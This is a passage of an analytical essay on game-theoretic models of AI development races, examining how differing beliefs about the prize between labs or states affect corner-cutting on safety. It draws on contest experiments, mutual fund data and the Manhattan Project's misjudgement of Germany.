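If two sceptical labs are racing and one becomes convinced, the newly convinced lab finishes more than five months earlier, while the other finishes only about half a month earlier. The sceptical lab does join the race, but so weakly that nearly all of the added danger comes from the convinced lab. If two convinced labs are racing and one loses interest, the lab that is still convinced finishes about two and a half months later. In this example, a sceptic slows a convinced rival more than the rival speeds up the sceptic.

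The last row of the table compares labs that disagree with labs that agree but have the same average stake in winning. In this model a lab's stake is Π/(Π + B), so prizes of 6 and 1.5 times B give stakes of 0.86 and 0.60. Two labs that each had the average stake of 0.73 would have prizes of about 2.7 times B. Disagreement lowers the chance of catastrophe from 52% to 50%, but the model's inputs are too uncertain to rely on such a small difference.

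The two labs would also agree on the best common pace, with both choosing to take 69 months. If a rule holds them to the same speed, each wins half the time whatever that speed is, so the size of the prize no longer affects how fast either wants to go. The convinced lab expects a payoff of about 3.2 times B under the rule and 2.1 times B in the race, where it wins 59% of the time. The sceptical lab expects 1.4 times B under the rule and 0.7 times B in the race. The convinced lab would therefore give up its better odds of winning for a much lower risk of catastrophe, provided that something stopped both labs from speeding up again.

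## Whether the convinced side is ahead or behind

The company that expects the most from the prize may not be the one closest to winning it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its capability lead divided by the *laggard's* stake. The same disagreement can therefore make the race safer if the convinced company is ahead and more dangerous if it is behind.

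With a gap of 0.2 and stakes of 0.8 for the convinced side and 0.2 for the sceptical side, the leader takes every precaution if the sceptical side is behind. If the convinced side is behind, the chance of disaster is 75%, the same as if both sides were convinced. It would be 60% if both stakes were 0.5.

A laggard in that model can only stay behind or cut enough corners to overtake. A real laggard might also wait and hope to catch up, or gamble on an inferior system.

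### A laggard that can wait or gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper, model two states racing to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each state waits or deploys. It can deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows or, from level 2 up, a less capable version that it understands better.
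2. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster that harms both states, or fails harmlessly. A more capable version is more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more dangerous.
3. If both states deploy, the more capable version gets the first try. If the versions are equally capable, chance decides which goes first.
4. If the race is still on, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

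A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1. Adding 1 to each value gives the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, so e is again the stake in winning.

We can solve the model with numbers from one of the draft's examples. Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge has an 11% risk of disaster per attempt, deploying one level below it has a 1% risk, and the chance of moving up a level is 1% per period. Suppose also that each attempt with level-1 technology has a 14% chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. A laggard at level 1 then wins on 3% of its attempts and causes a disaster on 11%. A leader at level 2 that uses the same technology wins on 13% and causes a disaster on 1%.

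These odds are very poor for the laggard, but it will still make an attempt if its stake is above about 0.79. At a stake of 0.8, the laggard loses 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.114 on average from each attempt by the leader, because the leader will probably win if the attempt ends the race. It loses 0.11 from an attempt of its own, so it slightly prefers its own attempt to the leader's.

With a stake of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the race has about a 7% chance of ending in disaster. With a stake of 0.8, it gambles, and the chance rises to 41%. If the gambling laggard reaches level 2 before the race ends, the chance falls to 7%, because it can then deploy the same technology with a 1% risk instead of 11%. At stakes below about 0.14, neither state deploys anything until it reaches level 3, and there is no risk.

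Stafford and colleagues find this pattern under a range of assumptions. A laggard gambles if it has both a high stake and technology good enough to give it some chance of winning. If either is missing, it holds back unless it catches up. They also find that the leader may take more risks to end the race before a gambling laggard causes a disaster. To illustrate the role of the stake, they suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might.

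Those two laggards have different stakes, but the model gives both states in a race the same stake. None of the draft's three extensions allows hostility to differ between sides. In the first, a disaster harms only the state that caused it. In the second, no knowledge level is completely safe. The third has more than two racers.

If one side can be ahead in the numerical example, the laggard's stake again decides the result. A laggard with a stake of 0.8 gambles even if the leader's stake is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 41%. If the two sides swap places, the laggard waits and the chance falls to 7%. The chance is also 7% when both stakes are 0.5, so this disagreement raises the risk when the convinced side is behind and doesn't change it when that side is ahead. Disagreement can reduce the risk if both sides would otherwise have high stakes. When both stakes are 0.85, the laggard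 gambles, but when the leader's is 0.95 and the laggard's is 0.75, the laggard waits.

Safety research can also lead a laggard with a modest stake to gamble. In another of the draft's examples, both stakes are 0.3. The laggard can be expected to hold back when deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a disaster risk between 17% and 20%. If research brings that risk just below 17%, both states deploy their most capable versions at once, and the overall danger rises. Further safety improvements then reduce it again.

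### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses or races, and a leader may let a reckless laggard try to overtake it. The researchers based the model's 15% risk of disaster from racing on surveys, including data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

As before, a state's own safe win is worth 1, a rival's is worth 1 − W and a disaster −C. W is the winner's advantage and C the cost of lost control. The leader wins with probability

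**1/(1 + exp(−d/σ)),**

where σ is technological uncertainty and d is the capability gap Δ. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.15 of capability, so d falls by 0.15 if only the laggard races and rises by 0.15 if only the leader does. With a gap of 0.2 and the lower setting for uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 62% of the time, compared with 88% if both states do the same thing.

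Suppose W is 1 and C is 2 for both states. If the laggard races, the leader expects 0.51 from pausing (0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 0.15 × 2) and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. If the leader pauses, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. The laggard wins 38% of the time, and the chance of disaster is just under 6%.

Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It is one of four outcomes, and the table shows the values of C that produce each when W is 1.

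| Name | What the states do | C if evenly matched | C if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | none |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | none | 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

If both states hold the same beliefs, Subversion needs a gap of at least about 0.13. With a smaller gap, a leader that paused alone would be too likely to lose.

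Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and C, but their formulas also work with separate values. For a gap of 0.2, Subversion requires (1 + C)/W to be at least 2.35 for the leader and less than 4.56 for the laggard. Subversion therefore becomes more likely if the leader is less interested in winning or more afraid of a disaster, or if the laggard is more interested in winning or less afraid of a disaster.

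| Leader's W | Laggard's W | Values of C that produce Subversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 to 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | none |

The range doubles when the leader is sceptical and the laggard is convinced, and disappears when the positions are reversed. The wider range can lower or raise the risk, depending on what the two states would otherwise do. At C = 0.5, two states with a W of 0.75 would both race, so a leader that pauses alone cuts the risk from 15% to 6%. At C = 3, they would both pause, so the disagreement raises the risk from zero to 6%.

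A larger prize also reduces C, because C is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Suppose a rival's safe win is worth nothing to either state, so that W is 1, and C starts at 4 for both. Both then pause. If the laggard's prize doubles, its C falls to 2 and it races. If the leader's prize doubles instead, both still pause. If it quadruples, both can still pause, but the leader would race if it expected the laggard to.

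More technological uncertainty makes Subversion less common. Extra speed adds less to the laggard's chance of winning, so a smaller fear of disaster is enough to make it pause. With σ at 0.2, Subversion occurs only when C is between 0.7 and 1.6.

The leader may be less willing to pause if it distrusts the laggard's engineering. Tan describes this effect, in which a side races to keep a more dangerous system from winning. Suppose W is 1 and the leader believes the laggard's system has a 30% risk of disaster instead of 15%. By the same equations, the leader pauses against a racing laggard only if C is at least 2.3, up from 1.35. If it thinks the laggard's risk is above about 51%, it races no matter how bad a disaster would be. A sceptical leader might therefore race because the laggard is convinced, if it takes the laggard's enthusiasm as a sign of carelessness.

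### The same beliefs in three models

The next table gives the chance of disaster in all three models. A convinced side has a stake of 0.8 and a sceptical side 0.2. The gap is 0.2 in the first two models and one knowledge level in the third. The results for unequal stakes are extensions that the models' creators did not publish.

| Leader | Laggard | Armstrong and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
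|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | Sceptical | 0% | 0% or 15% | 7% |
| Sceptical | Convinced | 75% | 6% | 41% |
| Convinced | Convinced | 75% | 15% | 41% |
| Sceptical | Sceptical | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Stake of 0.5 | Stake of 0.5 | 60% | 15% | 7% |

In every model, a convinced leader with a sceptical laggard can do as well as two sceptics. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this depends on trust, because both states will race if each expects the other to.

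The models give different results when a sceptical leader faces a convinced laggard. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that takes full precautions is certain to lose to a convinced laggard, so it keeps cutting corners even though it doesn't care much about winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader can pause and still probably win, so its indifference makes the race somewhat safer.

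The two models give more similar results if the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can commit first, because a sceptical leader would then prefer to be overtaken. The chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 20%.

Whether a leader slows down may also depend on what the laggard will do once it catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the laggard goes at full speed while the leader may wait for it. Waiting can lead to lasting safety if the laggard would keep to a safe pace after catching up. If the laggard would never slow down, the leader loses its advantage and gains only a short period of safety.

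In one of their examples, the leader is just ahead of its rival and level with safety research. Against a rival that never stops, holding back until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Their equations imply that if the leader expected its profits to grow with its own capability at a rate of 1.5, instead of the 2 in the example, it would gain by holding back for a while even against this rival.

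### Spending that changes the gap

A side that wants the prize more will often spend more on chips and researchers, so over time its beliefs can affect its position in the race. Stafford and colleagues assume a fixed rate of progress and leave spending for later work. They expect that if spending were included, effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where the laggard is about to give up.

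We can add spending to the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting a side buy capability before anyone chooses a safety level. Suppose the laggard's stake is 0.5 and the leader widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.3. The leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the leader values the prize at 4 and a disaster at −1, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 2, so it would pay up to 1 for the extra capability. A leader that values the prize at 1 would pay only up to 0.4. Valuing the prize more, which had no effect on the leader's safety when the gap was fixed, now makes the race safer. This effect stops once the gap equals the laggard's stake, because the leader is then completely safe and gains nothing from widening the gap further.

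If the convinced side starts behind, its spending first makes the race more dangerous. The table again uses stakes of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Position of the convinced side | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 behind | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 behind | 0.125 | 88% |
| Level | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 ahead | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 ahead | 1 | 0% |

Closing only half the gap hurts even the laggard. At 0.2 behind, the convinced side expects a payoff of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, but at 0.1 behind it expects only 0.025, because it is still losing and the leader has become more reckless. It gains from spending only if it overtakes the leader, but then it gains a great deal, so it has reason to spend heavily or not at all.

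If luck played a larger part in the race, the peak would be gentler. Catching up can even reduce the danger, as it did for the laggard that gambled in Stafford and colleagues' model. A laggard that gains only speed puts more pressure on the leader, but one that also learns how to make the technology safe no longer needs to take such large risks to compete.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. The effect on risk reverses at a critical number, above which every firm races at an expected loss.

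A lead can also make it easier to respond if restraint breaks down. In the two-country model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead gives the leader time because the follower must first catch up. A follower that relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader catches up faster. Stakes that favour the leader increase the time needed, so a convinced leader may need a larger lead to feel secure.

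### How contestants behave when they are behind

All these models assume that a contestant who is behind calculates well. Researchers have tested in several settings how contestants respond to falling behind, but none of those settings involved a disaster that would hit everyone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the closest test, an online experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the sixth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won a prize of 100 points, but its past unsafe choices could make it lose everything it had earned. For a winner that had always chosen unsafe development,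 the risk of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. When the players were level, one who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it. The data did not support the hypotheses that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who ran the experiment, had planned to test. They looked for these patterns afterwards, so the results need to be replicated.

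Investment funds provide much larger samples. Savers tend to move their money to the funds that did best over the calendar year, so a manager whose fund is behind in June has a reason to gamble. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that the volatility of returns rose more in the following months for funds that were behind at mid-year than for funds that were ahead.

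The leaders may be responsible for much of the difference, though it looks like evidence of desperate laggards. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) used 58,419 yearly records of funds from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did, and funds in the bottom fifth reduced theirs by 0.34 points more. Average volatility was about 20%.

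Chen and colleagues report that funds with bigger leads cut risk more, by about 0.63 points for each extra percentage point of lead. Leading funds also cut risk more as the end of the year approached. The researchers' model predicts this caution, but it also predicts that lagging funds will take as much risk as they can, which those funds did not do. One explanation the researchers offer is that managers who do badly may lose their jobs. An AI company that depends on impatient investors may be in a similar position, since a failed gamble could end the company as well as its hopes of winning.

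Motor racing suggests that being chased can encourage risk-taking more than being behind does. *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) used crashes to measure risk-taking in NASCAR, the American stock car series, from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked drivers were close enough to take their place, while close competitors above them had a smaller effect. The threat from below mattered most when the rankings had become fairly stable. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader cuts corners because a keen laggard is close behind.

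How much risk a laggard takes may also depend on whether the leader can copy its gamble. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which two people competed and each chose a safe or a risky strategy. The paper's theory predicts that the choice depends on the size of the lead and on how correlated the outcomes of the two risky strategies are, and participants mostly behaved as predicted. If both gambles would succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as the laggard. Two AI companies that use similar methods may be in this situation.

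The risks in these studies also differ from those of cutting corners. A volatile fund may gain or lose, whereas a developer that skips safety tests gains speed immediately and may suffer a large loss later. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models this second kind of risk, but its contestants also compete in an ordinary tournament.

If a disaster would harm everyone, a laggard that would benefit from a rival's safe win has something to lose by gambling, even if it has no hope of coming first. In the AI-race experiment, losers gained nothing from a rival's safe win, and the penalty for unsafe choices applied only to players who won or tied. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how reckless a sceptical laggard would be. But a laggard in a real AI race may already be exposed to the leader's risks, which gives it less reason to be careful. The experiment leaves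 this out too. Because it offered every participant the same prize, it also cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of wanting to win more.

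## Whether each side knows how much the other wants to win

In most of the models so far, each side knows how much the other has at stake, but real developers have to guess. A leader convinced that the prize is large could take every precaution and still beat a laggard who doubts it. If the leader wrongly believes the laggard is convinced too, it will cut corners to hold off a challenge the laggard was not going to make.

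We can estimate the effect of that mistake by extending the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the leader has a stake of 0.8 and is 0.2 ahead. It must set its safety level first, and the laggard then responds. The laggard's stake is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the leader acts on its best guess of which.

| Leader's guess | Laggard's real stake | Leader's safety | Laggard's response | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
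|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | stays behind | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | stays behind | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | stays behind | 0% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | overtakes | 20% | 0.16 |

The leader does far more harm by overestimating the laggard's interest in winning than by underestimating it. A leader that wrongly believes the laggard is keen to win raises the chance of disaster from zero to 75% and gives up three quarters of its own payoff. If the leader instead underestimates the laggard's interest, it loses the race, but the laggard can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so a disaster is less likely than if the leader had guessed correctly.

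In this example, the leader does best to take every precaution if it thinks the chance that its rival is sceptical is above about 11%, or above 25% if its own stake is 1. It needs more confidence when the rival might be only mildly sceptical. If the laggard's stake is either 0.8 or 0.5, the leader will raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4 only if it thinks the lower stake is at least 58% likely.

A leader that could watch its rival's precautions and respond at once would not have to guess how much the rival wants to win. It could start out careful and cut corners only if the rival did. Guessing matters when the work is secret or when the leader can't respond in time.

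The laggard could tell the leader that it is not very interested in winning, but the leader has little reason to believe this. A laggard with a stake of 0.2 expects a payoff of 0.8 if the leader takes every precaution and 0.2 if the leader's safety is 0.25, so it wants the leader to know the truth. A laggard with a stake of 0.8 gains even more from the same statement. Its payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.8, because it can overtake a leader that believes it and takes more precautions. What American and Chinese leaders say about their interest in winning is therefore weak evidence unless their spending and behaviour support it.

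### When each team knows only its own capability

Besides the cases in which teams know every capability or none, Armstrong and colleagues solve one in which each team knows its own capability, x, and not its rivals'. In equilibrium, the most capable team always wins. With two teams and a capability range of µ, the reasoning is as follows:

- A team wins if its rival's capability is below x, which has probability x/µ.
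- If the team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it also beats rivals slightly more capable than itself. Those rivals spend part of their extra capability on safety. If safety rises with capability at a rate of s′, the team's chance of winning goes up by ε/((1 − s′)µ).
- Winning instead of losing is worth es, because a rival of almost the same capability has almost the same safety level.
- The added danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is εx/µ.

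The gain equals the loss when es/(1 − s′) = x, and a safety level of x/(1 + e) satisfies this. For n teams the solution is

**a team's safety = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if x is as large as en − e + 1 or larger.**

More capable teams are more careful. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by cutting its precautions heavily. Stronger teams then have to cut some of their own precautions to stay ahead.

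The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with a stake of 0.5. (The figures for the middle case come from the formula above, because the risk formula that Armstrong and colleagues print for small µ appears to contain a misprint.)

| Capability range µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
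| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If each team does know its own, whether seeing the others' makes the race safer depends on how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When each team knows only its own capability, only a weak winner is dangerous, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities grows. When teams know every capability, the winner is dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, which remains fairly common. With a stake of 0.5, seeing the others' capabilities makes the race safer only if the range is below about 1.7, and with the maximum stake of 1 it never does.

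### Learning that a rival is close or far behind

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same model. Two states draw capabilities from a range and choose their safety levels, and each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

**exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),**

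where m is the decisiveness of the race.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart in capability, because extra speed is unlikely to change the result, but both cut their precautions sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so the race is safer when both states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

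The exception is a highly decisive race. In their main example, with a stake of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, open information becomes more dangerous once m passes 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning. The two settings for technological uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' model correspond to m values of 5 and 10, on either side of this boundary, so modest disagreements about the role of luck can reverse the advice. The difference in risk may also be small. If the better performer always wins, the founding model's formulas give a risk of about 49% in this example, whether or not information is open.

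The exception arises because, when two closely matched states can each see that the other is near, a small increase in the role of luck greatly reduces what either gains by cutting corners. Both therefore become more careful. States that know only their own capability can't tell whether the race is close, so they respond more slowly as the role of luck grows.

### When the stakes are secret

Both papers hide teams' capabilities but not their stakes, so teams always know how much their rivals want to win. Some of the reasoning also applies to hidden stakes, because the leader's safety is limited to the gap divided by the laggard's stake. A laggard that is 0.2 behind with a stake of 0.8 limits the leader's safety to 0.25, as does one that is 0.05 behind with a stake of 0.2. Learning that a rival doesn't care much about winning can therefore reassure the leader in the same way as learning that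 the rival is far behind.

The other effect should also apply here, since two sides may discover that they are equally keen to win. We can check this by extending the founding model again. Suppose neither side knows its own capability or the other's, the range µ is 1, and each side's stake is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2.

| Stakes | Chance of disaster if each side knows both stakes | Chance of disaster if each side knows only its own |
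|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 and 0.2 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 19% | 17% |

A sceptical side takes every precaution whether or not it knows how much its rival wants to win. When stakes are secret, a convinced side chooses a safety level of 0.72 against either kind of rival. If it knew its rival's stakes, it would choose 0.5 against a convinced rival and 0.82 against a sceptical one. Secrecy lowers the average risk slightly, but it nearly doubles the risk when a convinced side races a sceptical one.

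Tan's model of when to launch gives a similar result. Two sides that both value the prize at 100, and know it, launch when the chance of success is only 10%. Now suppose each still values the prize at 100 but thinks the other is equally likely to value it at 100 or at 20. A sceptical side, which values the prize at 20, would not launch until the chance of success reached 50%. When we solve the model with the earlier launch cost of 10 and disaster loss of 50, neither side launches before 35%, because rushing would be a waste if the rival turned out to be sceptical. But a convinced side whose rival is sceptical now launches between 35% and 50%, when it could have waited until 50% if it had known.

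Secret prizes also change how hard contestants try when there is no risk of disaster. Suppose each side's prize is equally likely to be 20 or 10. The table gives total effort in the auction, where the highest effort always wins, and in the raffle, where luck also matters. The figures for secret prizes come from solving both contests for this case.

| Prizes | Auction, prizes known | Auction, prizes secret | Raffle, prizes known | Raffle, prizes secret |
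|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 20 and 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Average | 11.3 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Secrecy raises average effort by 11% in the auction and leaves it unchanged in the raffle. The same holds for any two equally likely prize values, although the size of the increase in the auction varies. In both contests, two sides that value the prize differently try harder when the prizes are secret. In the auction, the average effort of that pair's convinced side doubles from 5 to 10, because it no longer knows that its opponent values the prize less.

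Secrecy about how much each side wants to win reduces safety most in the race that unequal beliefs about the prize could have made safer. In the average race, secrecy has a smaller effect and can either raise or lower safety.

### How long the Manhattan Project raced alone

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the best-known case of a leader that misjudged its rival. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had lost interest before the project formally began.

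*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces Germany's decisions about its uranium research. In December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The army's ordnance office therefore decided to give up its uranium project, which passed to the Reich Research Council and remained small. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had concluded that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile. The Manhattan Project formally started that August.

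The historian Mark Walker holds that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, while Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the programme even worked out how a bomb would function. Both accept that the German state never began an industrial effort. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started one by about mid-1940, but it had just defeated France and saw no need for them. Germany was behind mainly because it had never wanted the bomb enough to fund an industrial effort.

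The Allies could have found some of this out earlier from what German scientists were publishing, because how a country uses its best scientists is harder to fake than a statement of its intentions. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in the British programme, followed these journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a German book on cosmic rays. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that they had also inferred in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of leading American physicists had begun to vanish from the journals.

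It can be faked, however. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about a newly published German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind. He warned that the ignorance it showed might be feigned. A sceptical laggard in the model faces the same difficulty, since a keen rival would also like to look uninterested.

Allies were also slow to share reassuring news about a rival. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, and the Americans did not believe what they did hear. Ord finds it surprising that the United States and Britain spied so little on the German programme, given that fear of it was a main reason for their own.

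The decisive evidence came from the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research. The team reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and found a large collection of papers at the university, according to HistoryNet. That month its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, accepted this at the end of November or the beginning of December, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris on Wellerstein's 2012 article *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. By then the United States had been racing for more than two years against a rival that had dropped out.

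### Why it did not slow down

The project did not slow when Groves learned the truth. One of its uranium plants began processing material in January 1945, and its third plutonium reactor started up in February. It tested its first bomb in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

There is less evidence about whether the project took more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's judgement that it kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear. They also describe the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations had shown this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues worried until after the July test, which went ahead on schedule. However, the scientists already thought this shared disaster very unlikely, so they had less reason to add precautions than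 the leader in an AI race might have.

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. He was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and had joined to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 article, he recalls learning towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, and asking at once to go home. He sailed on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein reports that the story is less simple. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was partly pushed out, because he had refused to take British or American nationality and Groves did not want people who knew about the bomb scattering across the world after the war.

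Rotblat also asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Others may not have known that Germany had lost interest in the bomb, since Norris says that Groves tried to limit that news to keep the scientists working.

The prize was still large after Germany dropped out, which is the main objection to reading all this as evidence that leaders do not slow down when their rivals drop out. The United States was still at war with Japan, and many officials believed that a bomb would avoid a bloody invasion. Ord adds that some wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in controlling Japan, and to strengthen the American position in Europe. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944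 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible, though perhaps a little too perfect.

The objection is a good one, but neither Japan nor the Soviet Union was a close competitor in building the bomb. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, shows that American intelligence dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it seemed to lack the uranium, the industry and enough scientists. After the war, American experts expected no Soviet bomb before 1953. The project kept hurrying because it had a deadline. Ord describes a strict timetable for finishing the bombs before the war ended, because a later bomb would have been worth much less to the people funding it.

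A deadline can make a developer hurry as much as a rival can. In Gan's model, a single lab with no competitors accepts another month's delay if it improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. If the prize instead has a 10% chance of vanishing each month, as it might if a war were about to end, the lab requires an improvement of roughly 10%, more than the 8.3% that three competing labs require. The argument that a sceptical rival lets the leader slow down holds only if the leader is hurrying mainly to beat that rival.

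This also helps to explain why Rotblat and Groves reacted differently to the same news. Rotblat had wanted to prevent a German victory and saw little value in the bomb itself, so the news removed his reason to race. Groves wanted the bomb for what it could do, whether or not anyone else was building one. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support the research, was closer to Rotblat. He later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. News that a rival is not racing should slow people who fear the rival more than it slows people who want the prize.

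The news might also have had more effect if it had come sooner. In the summer of 1942 the project's large factories did not yet exist, and fear of Germany was one of the strongest arguments for building them. By 1944, Popp and colleagues point out, the project had become too large and expensive to stop.

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force in the late 1950s, hoping the Americans would give up the race. American planners believed they were behind and built faster. In 1961 they discovered that the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Here too the leader kept building after learning how far ahead it was, although its rival, unlike a sceptic who has left the race, was still determined and could catch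 up.

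## What experiments on contests with unequal prizes have found

Laboratory experiments are better suited than one wartime project with a deadline to showing how people usually behave when a rival is less interested in winning, because the experimenter decides what each person can win and what effort costs. The reassuring argument requires the disadvantaged side to give up or try less, and the advantaged side then to ease off. Experiments support the first step much more consistently than the second.

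### Do both sides try less?

Many of these experiments offer both people the same prize but make effort more productive for one of them. In theory, this is equivalent to giving that person a larger prize. Suppose two people buy raffle tickets for a prize of 1,000 points, and the first gets two tickets for each point spent while the second gets one. The first pays half as much per ticket, so should buy as many tickets as someone who pays full price for a chance at 2,000 points.

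March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, ran this raffle with 192 students in Munich. Each student played 30 rounds against changing opponents, with 600 points to spend in every round. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, in the last ten. In some sessions everyone got one ticket per point. In the others, one member of each pair got two. If one side gets η times as many tickets per point as the other, the equilibrium has both sides spend

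**prize × η/(η + 1)².**

Each side should spend a quarter of the prize when the sides are equal and two ninths of it when η is 2, which is 11% less.

*An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2009) reports a similar raffle, run in London for a prize of 200 points. Thirty people played an equal version, and another 30 played a version in which each point gave one side seven chances and the other side three. The table gives average spending in later rounds, after people had practised.

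| Experiment | Contestant | Predicted points | Observed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and Sahm, prize of 200 | Equal | 50 | 60 |
| | Disadvantaged | 44 | 54 |
| | Advantaged | 44 | 59 |
| March and Sahm, prize of 1,000 | Equal | 250 | 260 |
| | Disadvantaged | 222 | 191 |
| | Advantaged | 222 | 259 |
| Fonseca, prize of 200 | Equal | 50 | 85 |
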